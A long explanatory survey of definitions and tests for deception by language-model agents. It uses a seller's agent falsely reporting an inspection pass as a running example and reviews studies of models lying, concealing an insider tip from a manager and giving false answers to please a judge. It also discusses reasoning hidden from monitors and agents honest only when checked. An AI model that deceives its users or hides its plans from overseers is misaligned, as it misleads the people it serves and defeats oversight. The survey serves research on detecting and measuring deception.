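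To apply the test to the seller, suppose that its agent loses 1 by making a false report, perhaps because of the paperwork, and gains 10 if the buyer believes that the batch passed. The buyer will not believe this without the report.

1. Take the action and the outcome in question. The agent reported a pass, and the buyer believed it.
2. Choose an alternative that was open to the agent, here saying nothing.
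3. Compare the payoffs as things stand. The report pays 10 − 1 = 9 and silence pays 0.
4. Guarantee the outcome, so that the buyer believes that the batch passed whatever the agent does. The report still pays 9, but silence now pays 10.
5. If the alternative has become at least as good as the action, the outcome was the agent's reason for acting. Since 10 is more than 9, the agent made the report for the sake of the buyer's belief.

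In symbols, the condition is

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y held as under π]

where π is the policy the agent followed, π̂ is the alternative, U is its total payoff and Y is the set of guaranteed outcomes. Y must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set would satisfy the inequality. (The full definition guarantees each outcome only in the circumstances in which the agent intended it.)

The weak signaller passes the same test. Defending yields 2, while retreating yields 1 because the opponent then attacks. If the opponent were certain not to attack, retreating would yield 3, so the signaller defends to prevent the attack.

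Minimality excludes side effects from what an agent intended. Suppose the seller's agent writes "passed" only because a form rejects a blank, and that a completed form is worth 4 to it while the buyer's belief is worth nothing. The report is then worth 4 − 1 = 3. Silence would still be worth 0 if the buyer's belief were guaranteed, but it would be worth 4 if the form were guaranteed to go through. The agent therefore intended to complete the form and did not intend the buyer to believe the report, even if it foresaw that the buyer would. If the belief is instead worth 10 and the completed form 4, the report is worth 13. Silence would be worth at least that much only if both outcomes were guaranteed, which would make it worth 14, so the agent intended both.

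An agent can also intend an outcome as a means to something else. A seller's agent intends the buyer to hold a belief if it wants a sale and needs that belief to get it. This fits the formula for a lie with an objective. If the agent applies the test using its own beliefs about the world, a lie that fails can still be intentional, as the definition of lying requires.

Intention in this sense does not follow all the rules for I_a in BIC, where every agent intends every theorem. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent cannot intentionally cause something that would happen whatever it did, so it cannot intend a theorem. The proof that a lie combined with an intentional sincere statement is still a lie relies on BIC's rule that agents intend every theorem. Anyone using the counterfactual test must therefore test the intention behind the combined statement separately.

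In small games, a program can check the conditions for deception in every possible circumstance, as in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023). During training, the program rejected any new policy that was deceptive compared with the best honest policy found so far. In the signalling game, the agent learned to retreat when weak. In a second game, the agent could earn something only by informing the other player. It learned to report truthfully with this check, but learned nothing under an alternative method that removed its incentive to influence the other player. These games had one step and known payoffs, whereas most negotiations between language-model agents have several steps and unknown payoffs.

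### Running the test on language models

A checker usually does not know a language model's payoffs. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version of the test, which requires only that the agent change its behaviour when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that maximises its payoff under every change to its environment and departs from the alternative only when it gains by doing so.

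The second assumption matters for lies because a language model can produce a false sentence with almost no effort. If reporting a pass did not lower the agent's utility in the example, then once the buyer's belief was guaranteed, the agent would get 10 whether it reported a pass or stayed silent. It would have no reason to stop reporting a pass, so the checker might see no change even though the agent had wanted the buyer to believe the report. A change would be more likely if each claim required an extra tool call that set back the agent's own task.

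In 2024 Ward and colleagues demonstrated the test on GPT-4, now an older model. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. By the test's criterion, GPT-4 therefore intended to elicit "banana" but not "apple".

The test worked less well in a third case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had translated the text so that the user would learn to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the added sentence may have made it put more weight on avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did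 more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4. The same could happen if a checker tells the seller's agent that the buyer already trusts the batch, so the checker should also try an unrelated sentence about the buyer as a control, like the apple in the banana example.

Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues (2023), working under Ward's supervision, had earlier made a less formal argument for intention. They trained language models to answer questions about short passages, rewarding some for approval from a judge model that was reliably wrong about fruit and training others on answers the judge had approved. The models learned to give false answers about fruit, and larger models confined their false answers more closely to that subject. When a passage said that apples had low potassium, a trained GPT-3.5 said they had high potassium. When the passage said the level was high, the model denied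 that it was low but called apples a poor source of potassium. Hofstätter and colleagues offer this pair of answers as evidence that the model did not believe what it said, though the question changed along with the passage and the second answer contradicts itself. They then argue that the models intended the judge to rate them as truthful, because that was the goal of their training. But a learned habit of contradicting passages about fruit would produce the same answers, and the researchers left a proper test of intention to later work.

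The more recent *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) varied what the hearer knew. Two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played a trading system called Alpha that had traded on a secret tip about a merger. Alpha's manager, Amy, then asked whether it had received non-public information. In one condition Amy knew only what Alpha reported, and in the other she already knew about the tip, so denying it could not mislead her. A reflex to deny the tip would be equally strong in both conditions, but Amy's ignorance raised the preference for concealing it by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen, measured from the probabilities the models gave to each answer.

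The effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. The role of the payoff was also unclear. Telling Alpha to maximise returns made both models more inclined to conceal the tip, even when concealment would forfeit the gains from the trade. An agent that concealed the tip to earn more should have become less inclined to conceal it in that case. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because the models had not represented the payoffs reliably.

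Shkolnikov also shows why a checker should not infer intention from a single message. The models read a log and answered a factual question about it, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. When the sampling settings allowed the false answer, about one sampled answer in five was false, sometimes even though the model had given the true answer a higher probability. A seller's agent that reports a pass in one run out of twenty may have sampled an unlikely token. The checker should rerun the disputed message many times, with and without the guaranteed outcome, and compare how often the agent makes the false claim.

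An agent may also get its strategy from its prompt. Giving Alpha an explicit tactic for hiding the tip raised the preference for concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving it only a goal and a reason to conceal. Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment shows a deceptive objective originating in a model. The formula for lying doesn't depend on where an intention came from. A seller's agent that misleads buyers on its operator's instructions can therefore still be lying, though the intention's origin matters more when the buyer wants to know whom to blame.

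### Scoring intention without a motive

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the model a reason to mislead, but Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, looked for deception in answers to ordinary logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists, in random order, who can contact whom, and asks whether the first person in a chain can reach the last. The answer is yes in half of the basic puzzles, where the chain is complete, and no in the rest, where one link is missing. After a puzzle with a missing link, the researchers ask the model about a shorter part of the chain that includes the same gap.

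The researchers calculate two scores. The deceptive intention score measures whether the model does better on complete chains or on broken ones:

ρ = ½ ln[(a_C/a_B) × (a_C′/a_B′)]

Here a_C and a_B are the shares of correct answers on complete and broken chains, and a_C′ and a_B′ are the same shares when the question asks whether the first person *cannot* reach the last. Combining the two wordings cancels a general preference for saying yes or no. A positive score means the model tends to invent links, which Wu and colleagues call fabrication, and a negative score means it tends to deny real ones, which they call concealment.

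The deceptive behaviour score, δ, is the share of broken chains on which the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right, again averaged over both wordings. Wu and colleagues treat the answer to the short question as the model's belief and the answer to the long question as what it chose to express.

The study tested 16 models, now outdated, on chains of 3 to 80 people, with 1,000 questions for each type and length. Both scores rose with length for most models, but weaker models' scores fell again on the longest chains, where they began to guess. Across models, the two scores had a rank correlation above 0.69. On chains of ten people, δ was 0.62 for GPT-4.1 mini, 0.28 for GPT-4o and 0 for o3-mini and o4-mini. Most models kept to one direction. For example, o3-mini denied links and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented them. Larger models tended to score lower, but the relationship was weak.

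Wu and colleagues argue that high values of both δ and ρ are strong evidence of deception, though they accept that neither is enough alone, since a high δ could come from guessing and a high ρ from a consistent mistake. But a model that overlooks gaps in long lists would also score high on both. Suppose it gets 95% of complete chains right and 40% of broken ones, whichever way the question is worded. Then ρ is ln(0.95/0.40), or 0.86. If it notices the gap in the short follow-up for 50 of every 60 broken chains it got wrong, δ is 0.5. This model failed to draw a conclusion from what it read (a failure of closure), but it did not try to mislead anyone.

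Shkolnikov makes similar objections, and adds that nothing in the puzzles shows how misleading the user would benefit the model or serve any goal it has. Wu and colleagues tried a prompt in which the user claimed a "strong intuition" that a path existed. This pushed ρ towards fabrication in the two models they report but barely changed δ. This shows that the models leaned towards the user's opinion. To test for intention, Wu and colleagues would also have had to vary whether the answer could change what the user believed.

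### Intention in written reasoning

If the seller's agent writes "the buyer must not find out about the failure" and then reports a pass, its intention to mislead seems clear. Smith and colleagues agree that such statements are usually enough to decide how to label a transcript, but they warn that researchers who take all their labels from written reasoning will label as honest every lie the model does not spell out.

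This problem may get worse as models become more capable. In 2025 Smith and colleagues observed that models were much less capable when they could not write out their reasoning, and that the most sophisticated deception the researchers knew of still relied on written reasoning. A more capable model might plan a deception without writing anything down, write its reasoning in a code that a monitor cannot read, or reason in a form other than natural language. It might also infer that it must keep its plans out of the text to avoid detection.

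Asking an agent afterwards why it made a statement gives even weaker evidence. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so the model could not yet have made a choice specific to one run. When asked later, the models still named an option, and their answers were spread across all ten. Once an option appeared in the conversation, the models gave explanations that matched it. A seller's agent could likewise invent an innocent or a guilty motive for a report after making it. Reasoning written before the message, including the private plans that some experiments collect in repeated games, avoids this problem but may still leave out the real reason. Such reasoning may be most useful for suggesting which outcome to guarantee in a counterfactual test.

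### Dropping the intention clause

Some philosophers leave intention out of the definition of lying, so that the frightened witness who expects nobody to believe the testimony still counts as a liar. Smith and colleagues consider the same change for language models, with a detector that looks for any statement the model believes to be false. It would catch lies told to mislead, along with many harmless falsehoods. The cost of dropping the clause is different for each of the modal definitions:

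| Definition | What remains without intention | What it then wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | a says σ and believes it is false | Fiction, role-play, polite formulas, openly wrong answers |
| Bullshit | The basic formula, which never mentioned intention | Nothing new |
| Withholding | a believes σ and does not say it | Everything the agent believes and leaves unsaid |
| Half-truth | a truthfully says σ, thinks b takes it to imply a false δ, and does not correct this | Misunderstandings that a foresees but does not want |
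| Deception by lying | a says something it believes is false, and b believes it as a result | False beliefs that a caused without aiming to |

This drawback is minor for lies in commerce, because a seller's agent has little occasion to write fiction for a buyer, and both parties can agree in advance that inspection reports are serious assertions. The checker can then treat any report that the agent believed false as a lie, and keep the counterfactual test for disputed cases. But a checker that looks only for false statements will miss half-truths, silence and the weak signaller's decision to defend. A broader definition of deception goes too far if it also drops the belief requirement. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) drops it, so an AI can have an incentive to deceive a person by denying them information that the AI itself does not have.

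An omission counts as withholding only if the agent intended to keep the other party ignorant or had an agreed duty to disclose, because any agent leaves most of what it believes unsaid. The counterfactual test can provide evidence of that intention. Suppose the seller's agent leaves the failed test out of its report to the buyer. The checker can have a copy of the agent write the same report for an archive that the buyer will never open, so the buyer will stay ignorant whatever the report includes. If the agent left the failure out to save space, the copy should leave it out too. If the copy consistently includes it, the agent probably left it out of the buyer's report to keep the buyer from finding out.

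## Defining deception by its effect on the listener

Testing what the seller's agent believed or intended usually requires rerunning it or reading its activations, which a buyer cannot do if another firm runs the agent. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for auditing AI systems from their conversations, rejects definitions of deception based on intention because a transcript does not establish what the speaker intended. A behavioural definition needs only the message, the facts and the listener's beliefs, and the buyer can examine the listener because it is the buyer's own agent.

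### Tarsney's and Dung's definitions

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) calls a statement deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs about that question away from those the listener would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Under these conditions, the listener has seen all the relevant public information and had enough time to think about it, but Tarsney does not assume that the listener reasons well.

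Suppose a person has a credence of 0.5 in some claim and would have a credence of 0.6 under semi-ideal conditions. A statement that lowers the credence to 0.4 is deceptive, and so is one that raises it to 0.9, because both values are further from 0.6 than 0.5 is.

Tarsney compares the listener's beliefs with semi-ideal ones rather than with the truth to avoid permitting paternalism. If only accuracy mattered, an AI system could hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects, so that people would correctly believe that vaccines are generally safe, without counting as deceptive. The definition is meant for statements to people and covers only public information, so trading partners who adopted it for their agents would have to add private records such as inspection reports.

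Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, defines the capacity to deceive rather than a deceptive statement. A system has this capacity if it can cause false beliefs, or prevent true ones, and does so because this serves its goals. In Dung's thin sense of "goal", a system has one if attributing it helps to explain or predict what the system does. An opossum that plays dead by reflex therefore qualifies, because the predator's false belief helps it survive. Dung compares systems that can deceive on five dimensions: skill, learning, inclination to deceive, awareness of the situation, and how explicitly the system represents what it is doing.

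Neither Tarsney's definition nor Dung's refers to what the speaker believes, but the causal definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* does. Tarsney's is easier to apply to a disputed message. The word "because" in Dung's is meant to exclude accidents.

### Belief misalignment

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measure how far a conversation moves a listener from the truth. Their score, belief misalignment, is

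M = (1/n) × (Σ|φᵢ − bᵢ,end| − Σ|φᵢ − bᵢ,start|)

where φᵢ is 1 if fact i is true and 0 if it is false, bᵢ is the listener's belief about that fact at the start or end, and n is the number of messages from the speaker. A positive score means that the listener ended up further from the truth. In one of their examples, a buyer is wrong about two of five features of a house, and an honest seller corrects both errors. They count three updates, so M is (0 − 2)/3, or −0.67.

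They generated about 24,000 dialogues between language models in four settings:

- a seller persuades a buyer to view a house
- a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy
- a charity worker asks someone to donate part of a $2 bonus
- two agents bargain over books, hats and balls

A separate language model estimated the listener's beliefs. Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness, and belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788. This compares with 0.738 for a score that measures how far beliefs moved in either direction, and 0.672 for the share of messages that a judge model labelled deceptive. With only 60 dialogues, the gap between 0.788 and 0.738 could easily be due to chance.

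The eight models Abdulhai and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, are now outdated. The paper reports that models deceive in about 26% of turns without being told to, which matches the judge model's average across the four settings. Belief misalignment, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged 0.41, but this is not a rate of deception and may not show that the models misled anyone on average. In the house setting, the original scores mostly ranged from −1 to 0.5. If the paper rescaled them linearly over that range, a conversation that left the buyer no better or worse informed would score 0.67. The setting's average of 0.42 would then mean that buyers ended up closer to the truth on average.

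The score is more useful for comparing models. In the house setting, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.20 and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.67, but in the nutrition setting the tuned version scored lower, at 0.33 compared with 0.52.

Abdulhai and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to keep its misalignment score low when selling houses. It scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version, which they report as a 77.6% reduction. That percentage depends on where the rescaled score puts zero. The trained model also earned a lower reward on the sales task, 0.40 compared with 0.53. Ordinary fine-tuning on filtered dialogues reduced the task reward less, to 0.52, but gave a higher misalignment score of 0.25. Telling a model to be truthful did not reliably keep the score low, and a 70B Llama model given this instruction scored 0.75.

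An example from Abdulhai and colleagues shows how much the belief misalignment score depends on the estimates of the listener's beliefs. A charity worker avoids mentioning that the charity has no large team and has not yet helped 100 children. The judge model labels no messages as deceptive, but belief misalignment is 0.25, and the paper concludes that the score has detected deception by omission. According to the recorded beliefs, though, the donor was already wrong about both facts before the worker said anything. The records show two new errors during the conversation. The donor came to believe that the charity had high administrative costs and that it was not planning a kitchen in Kenya, although the worker had talked about the kitchen at length. Neither error favors the charity, so they look more like mistakes by the model estimating the donor's beliefs. The omission added nothing to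 the score because it left the donor's false beliefs unchanged.

### Rerunning the listener

To measure a statement's effect by Tarsney's definition, we would need to know what people believe without it, what they believe after it, and what they would believe under semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney considers this unrealistic on a large scale, since evaluating one AI model would take thousands of hours of people's time. A person also can't unhear a message. If the listener is a language-model agent, its operator can copy it and run the copies separately:

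1. Copy the buyer's agent, including its prompt, memory and conversation, as it was just before the message.
2. Give the message to one copy and not to the other.
3. Ask both copies, in the same neutral words, how likely it is that batch 7 passed.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the average answers with the facts.

Suppose batch 7 failed. The buyer's agent has an average credence in a pass of 0.40 without the seller's message and 0.85 with it. Since the true value is 0, the message moved the agent |0 − 0.85| − |0 − 0.40| = 0.45 further from the truth. With cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8, the agent went from having no belief to believing that the batch passed. The rerun also shows that the message caused this change, as the modal definition of deception requires. Comparing beliefs before and after a conversation cannot establish this, because the buyer might have read something else in the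 meantime.

A third copy can represent the buyer under semi-ideal conditions. If it reads the inspection record, has time to reason and gives a credence of 0.05, the message moved the buyer's credence from 0.35 above that figure to 0.80 above it, again a shift of 0.45. The two standards can disagree when the record is wrong. If the question is whether the parts are free of defects, and the inspectors missed a defect, a copy that reads the record might give a credence of 0.95. The seller's message then moves the buyer towards the semi-ideal belief and away from the truth.

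The measured effect also depends on what "without the message" means. If the buyer has just asked for the result, they may take silence as a sign of failure, so a reply such as "the result is not available yet" may be a fairer comparison. To measure an omission, the checker should compare the report the seller sent with the same report plus the missing result. In the charity example, this would show whether mentioning the facts would have corrected the donor's false beliefs.

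If two sellers' agents make the same false claim, removing either message alone may change nothing, so the checker should also test removing both. Random variation is easier to handle. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.15, running each copy 20 times gives the difference a standard error of about 0.05, small compared with a shift of 0.45.

### Habitual liars and the meaning of a signal

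A message's effect depends on what the listener expects from the speaker. Suppose 80% of batches pass, but one seller reports a pass for every batch. A buyer that has learned this can't learn from the report whether a batch passed, so its credence stays at 0.80. The rerun shows no shift, so none of the false reports counts as deceptive.

The same problem arises in signalling games, in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver acts on the signal. The signals have no meaning at first and acquire it through use. According to *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms considers a signal deceptive if it benefits the sender and makes the receiver think the true state less likely or a false one more likely.

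The blog post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* uses fireflies to illustrate the problem. A new area contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and neither with probability 1/2. Mates flash a signal, and predators start to imitate it. At first, a firefly that sees the flash is certain that it has found a mate. Once the species has adapted, a firefly that sees the flash assigns probability 2/3 to a mate and 1/3 to a predator. If a predator sent the flash, the firefly's probability for the true state has risen from 1/6 to 1/3, so the signal seems to have informed the firefly.

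In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis accept this conclusion. They concede that the predator's signal seems deceptive but hold that it does not actually mislead the receiver. Their paper *Animal deception and the content of signals* gives a new account of what signals mean, under which the signal does mislead the receiver.

*Propositional Content in Signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019) instead takes a signal's meaning from the part of the game in which sender and receiver want the same thing. A firefly that flashes for a mate and the firefly that approaches both benefit from finding each other, so the flash means "mate", and a predator that uses it sends a false signal. By the same reasoning, "passed" gets its meaning from sellers with good batches, who want buyers to know the truth.

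Lies can also work on a listener who knows how common they are. A comment on the blog post gives the example of a population that is 49% good and 51% evil, where the only liars are evil people who make up 2% of the population. If a stranger says "I'm good", the probability that this is true rises from 49% to 49/51, or about 96%, so an evil liar who says it is still almost completely trusted.

The reply based on common interest suits language-model agents because a model learns what "passed" means from a vast amount of text by other speakers, and one seller's habits barely affect that. A checker can therefore run one copy of the listener with its memory of the seller, to see whether this buyer was misled, and another without that memory, to see how the message would affect a buyer who took the words in their usual sense.

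Whether a check detects deception also depends on which question it asks. In another comment on the blog post, a seeker is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two thirds of witnesses point the right way and the rest point the opposite way. If the object is in the north and a hostile witness says "south", the seeker's credence in the north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but its credence in the south rises to 2/3, so the seeker goes the wrong way. The total distance between the seeker's credences and the truth, summed over all four directions as in belief misalignment, also falls, from 1.5 to 1.33. The checker would notice the deception only by asking about the south or by observing where the seeker goes.

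Almost any message would look deceptive if a checker tested its effect on every belief the listener holds. Martínez shows in *Deception as Cooperation* that theories like Skyrms's class some fully cooperative signalling as deceptive. Suppose a seller and a buyer have agreed that batches of grades A and B will both be reported as "good". An honest report that a grade B batch is "good" makes the buyer more confident that it is grade A, which it is not. A checker should therefore decide in advance which questions matter to the buyer's decision.

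### Three difficult cases

In each of these cases, batch 7 failed its inspection as a whole, and the rerun measures the buyer's credence that it passed:

| Case | Without the message | With the message | Shift from the truth | Modal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller's agent misreads the log and reports a pass | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 | Sincere statement |
| The seller's agent lies to a buyer that has already seen the result | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | Lie |
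| The seller's agent truthfully says that the batch passed the visual check, to hide a failed pressure test | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 | Half-truth |

The rerun gives the same result for an honest misreading as for a successful lie. Tarsney's definition counts both as deceptive because it is part of a proposal to hold AI systems to stricter standards than people. A buyer may not need to tell them apart if it only wants to correct its agent's beliefs, but it does if it is deciding whether to trust the seller again.

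Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, argues that Dung's definition counts some errors as deception, although it seems to exclude them by requiring that the false belief help to explain the behaviour. In Thormann's example, Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so on a Monday she tells John that it is Tuesday. When John makes fun of her, she shows him the phone to prove her point. She causes a false belief, and she does so because John will stop mocking her if he believes her, but she is mistaken about the date herself. According to Thormann, Dung agrees that a system's beliefs, if it has any, matter more than whether the false belief serves its goals.

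The checker could separate errors from deception by varying the speaker's incentives. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) uses "strategic deception" for a system that can tell the truth when it has reason to but misleads selectively when that benefits it. If the seller's agent still reports a pass when it gains nothing from a sale, it probably misread the log. This test requires access to the speaker, so it loses the main practical advantage of a behavioural definition. Some philosophers doubt that deception requires an intention to mislead. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* argues that people sometimes deceive even when they intend not to.

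A lie that the listener doesn't believe produces no shift in the listener's beliefs. A score of zero is right if deception has to succeed, but a checker that records only shifts will miss the lie. If the buyer's agent is sceptical enough to infer the opposite of what it hears, the lie even scores better than silence. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can be too low when the listener is sceptical and too high when the listener overreacts to small cues.

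Tarsney's phrase "tends to" suggests solving this problem by testing the message on several listeners with different information and levels of trust. If it moves most of them away from the truth, it is deceptive even though this buyer was not fooled. *ASSERT* avoids the problem by comparing a system's claims with the evidence for them, whether or not anyone believes the claims.

The approach works best on true statements that mislead. A search for false statements would find nothing wrong with the seller's report, but the rerun shows that it misled the buyer. Tarsney gives the example of a carmaker that advertises a safety award without mentioning that a rival won one from a more credible organisation.

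The checker still has to test the right belief. If it tests only what the buyer believes about whether the batch passed the visual check, the seller's message makes the buyer more accurate. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a buyer who is truthfully told that a house has many bathrooms and wrongly infers that it has many bedrooms. In their reverse case, a seller lies that a small house is big, and the buyer correctly infers that it has many bedrooms. They left such connections between facts out of their experiments because human raters would have found them hard to judge. The rerun also cannot distinguish a half-truth from a mistaken inference that the seller did not want.

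### Deception that looks like honesty

Thormann's broader objection is that skilled deception may look the same as honesty in an agent's behaviour. An agent might tell the truth in every test and mislead buyers only when it is confident that nobody can check. A behavioural definition also gives researchers no guidance on what to look for inside the model.

Thormann therefore returns to a mentalistic definition, but with less demanding versions of belief and desire. A "g-belief" that p and a "g-desire" for q are states whose joint function is to produce behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is true. Changing either state must also be able to change the behaviour. A thermostat meets this condition because it combines a measured temperature with a target, and either can change. A table does not meet it, and neither does an animal's warning call if it always triggers the same response.

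An agent E then strategically deceives another agent A about p if:

1. E's behaviour causes A to g-believe p, which is false, or prevents A from g-believing that p is false.
2. E g-believes that p is false.
3. E behaves this way because it g-desires this effect on A and g-believes that the behaviour will produce it.

These conditions exclude Mary's mistake, because she believes that it is Tuesday. They also exclude the opossum's reflex and false claims that a model makes at random. Thormann considers strategic deception more dangerous than these cases, since an agent that tracks what each listener believes can adapt its deception to that listener.

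A behaviourist can reply that the objection confuses the speaker's behaviour with its effect. A lie may sound exactly like an honest report, but if batch 7 failed and the buyer's credence that it had passed rose to 0.85, the rerun will detect the change however skilled the seller is. Tarsney argues that a system that can persuade people to buy a harmful product is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Thormann agrees, but thinks internal states are a better guide to which systems can do this.

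This reply works only when the checker can establish the facts. If the seller controls the only record of the inspection, the checker can measure how much the message changed the buyer's beliefs but not whether it made them less accurate. The checker also learns nothing about what the seller will say to real buyers by rerunning the listener after an honest test conversation. In these situations, a reliable way of reading the seller's internal states would provide information that no behavioural test can.

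That method does not exist yet. Thormann cites evidence that models internally represent the beliefs of characters in stories, but acknowledges that nobody has adequately shown that models use these representations to choose deceptive answers. To test this, Thormann proposes training a probe to detect when another agent acquires a false belief, then checking whether the probe responds as a model gives a deceptive answer. Thormann would then alter the activations the probe relies on to see whether the model deceives less well. The listener rerun could help select examples for this experiment, because it identifies which messages gave the listener a false belief.

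## Writing honesty as public commitments

A buyer that cannot examine the seller's agent or its records still has the messages. Under a commitment-based definition, the seller took on an obligation by sending the report on batch 7, whatever its agent believed at the time.

### Why the meaning of a message has to be public

In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Munindar Singh argues for this approach in open systems, such as online markets, where different parties build the agents and each agent serves its own user. A communication standard for such agents is useful only if someone can check that they comply with it. Observers cannot check compliance with FIPA's sincerity rule for "inform" messages because they cannot see what the agent believes. Singh adds that even someone who knew exactly how an agent was built could not identify a unique set of beliefs and intentions.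 This is especially true of language models.

Singh also argues that communication works by public convention. Raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid whether or not the person meant to bid, and clicking "submit" on a shopping site authorises a charge to the customer's card. Beliefs and intentions may still help a developer design an agent, but they cannot alone determine what its messages mean.

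*Multiagent Systems*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a merchant who tells a customer that a shipment will arrive on Wednesday, but it doesn't. The merchant may have believed the statement, not believed it, or been unsure and wanted to close the deal. The customer could find out only by auditing the merchant's databases, which rarely happens in business. If the merchant's agent is a language model, even an audit may show only what the agent had read.

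### The life of a commitment

A social commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a content:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, content)

If the condition comes true, the debtor owes it to the creditor to make the content true. In the textbook's example, C(EBook, Alice, $12, BNW) means that the bookseller EBook will send Alice *Brave New World* if she pays $12. The condition of an unconditional commitment is ⊤, which is always true.

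Suppose the seller's agent offers to deliver batch 7 by Friday if the buyer pays $900 by Wednesday. The commitment can then develop in several ways:

| Event | Effect on the commitment |
|---|---|
| The seller sends the offer | Created: the seller owes delivery if the buyer pays |
| The buyer pays by Wednesday | Detached: the seller now owes delivery unconditionally |
| Wednesday passes without payment | Lapsed: the seller owes nothing |
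| The batch arrives by Friday | Discharged: the seller has done what it owed |
| Friday passes without delivery, after payment | Violated |
| The buyer lets the seller off | Released: the seller no longer owes delivery |
| The seller hands the job to a warehouse | Delegated: the warehouse becomes the debtor |
| The buyer resells the batch | Assigned: the buyer's customer becomes the creditor |

*Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution* (Yolum and Singh, 2002) defines operations such as release and delegation in the event calculus, a logic for working out which facts hold after a series of events. A program with the message log can therefore compute who owes what at any point. The messages don't have to arrive in a fixed order, so a customer can pay before formally accepting an offer without violating the protocol.

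In this system, an unconditional commitment that is still open when the interaction ends signals a violation. But a long trading relationship may have no clear end, so a monitor also needs deadlines. *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2002) attaches a time interval to the content of each commitment. If a delivery is due by Friday and doesn't arrive, the content becomes false and the program marks the commitment as violated. The paper also adds a "precommitment" state for requests, because an agent usually can't commit another agent just by asking. The other agent can accept or reject the precommitment.

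Fornara and Colombetti allow only the creditor to cancel a commitment, while Yolum and Singh allow the debtor to cancel it, usually in exchange for a new commitment that makes up for the old one. Without some restriction, a seller that was going to miss Friday's deadline could cancel on Thursday and never violate anything. Delegation creates a similar loophole, because Yolum and Singh's definition removes the original debtor without requiring the creditor's consent. A dishonest seller could pass its commitments to an agent that cannot meet them. Singh's remedy is the metacommitment, a commitment about how agents may handle their other commitments. For example, the market could require the buyer's consent to any delegation.

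The parties may also disagree about which commitments exist. If the buyer pays on Wednesday evening but the payment message arrives on Thursday, the buyer will conclude that the seller owes delivery and the seller will conclude that the offer has lapsed. *Tosca* (2017) calls it "commitment alignment" when agents draw compatible conclusions about their commitments, and describes a way to generate protocols that support it. Chopra and colleagues point out that a seller still waiting for payment cannot tell whether the buyer never sent it or the network delayed it. One of their tools lets the seller's agent send up to five daily reminders, stopping if the payment arrives. A monitor should compare both parties' logs before it reports a violation.

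### What an assertion commits the speaker to

Promises to deliver goods fit this scheme easily, but "batch 7 passed" describes something that has already happened. Singh's account of assertion draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that every communication implicitly makes three claims that a listener can challenge. For a speaker x who informs a hearer y that p, Singh turns each claim into a commitment:

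| x commits to | Formula | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| p being true | C(x, y, p) | Find out whether p is true |
| believing p | C(x, y, B_x p) | Find out what x believes |
| being entitled to say p | C(x, G, "if x informs y that p, then p") | Appeal to an authority that the group recognises |

Here G is the group in which the agents communicate, and the formulas omit the condition because these commitments are unconditional. Singh explains the entitlement commitment as having reason to know p, but the formula requires the message to be a reliable sign of p, which is slightly different. Suppose a seller sends "today's batch passed" every day without looking at the results. On a day when the batch passed, the seller keeps the truth commitment but breaks the entitlement commitment, because it would have sent the same message after a failure.

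The belief commitment brings back the problem that public commitments were meant to avoid. The seller is now committed to the buyer to B_seller passed(batch7), and no message in the log can show that it has met this commitment. Singh acknowledges that a speaker might reveal insincerity through contradictory statements or other actions, but inferring beliefs from these requires strong assumptions about how the agent works, and Singh concludes that the belief commitment is unusable in open systems. For a language-model agent, a checker would again need neutral questions, a probe or decisions that depend on the belief. The parties could agree on such a test in advance and let an auditor run it, but the seller would then be committed to passing the test rather than to having the belief.

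Fornara and Colombetti leave belief out of their system. Informing someone of p does nothing except commit the speaker to p being true. Promising has the same definition, so an agent that reports that it will deliver on Friday has also promised to do so. They acknowledge that this ignores speech act theory's distinction between assertions, which have to match the world, and promises, which the speaker has to make true.

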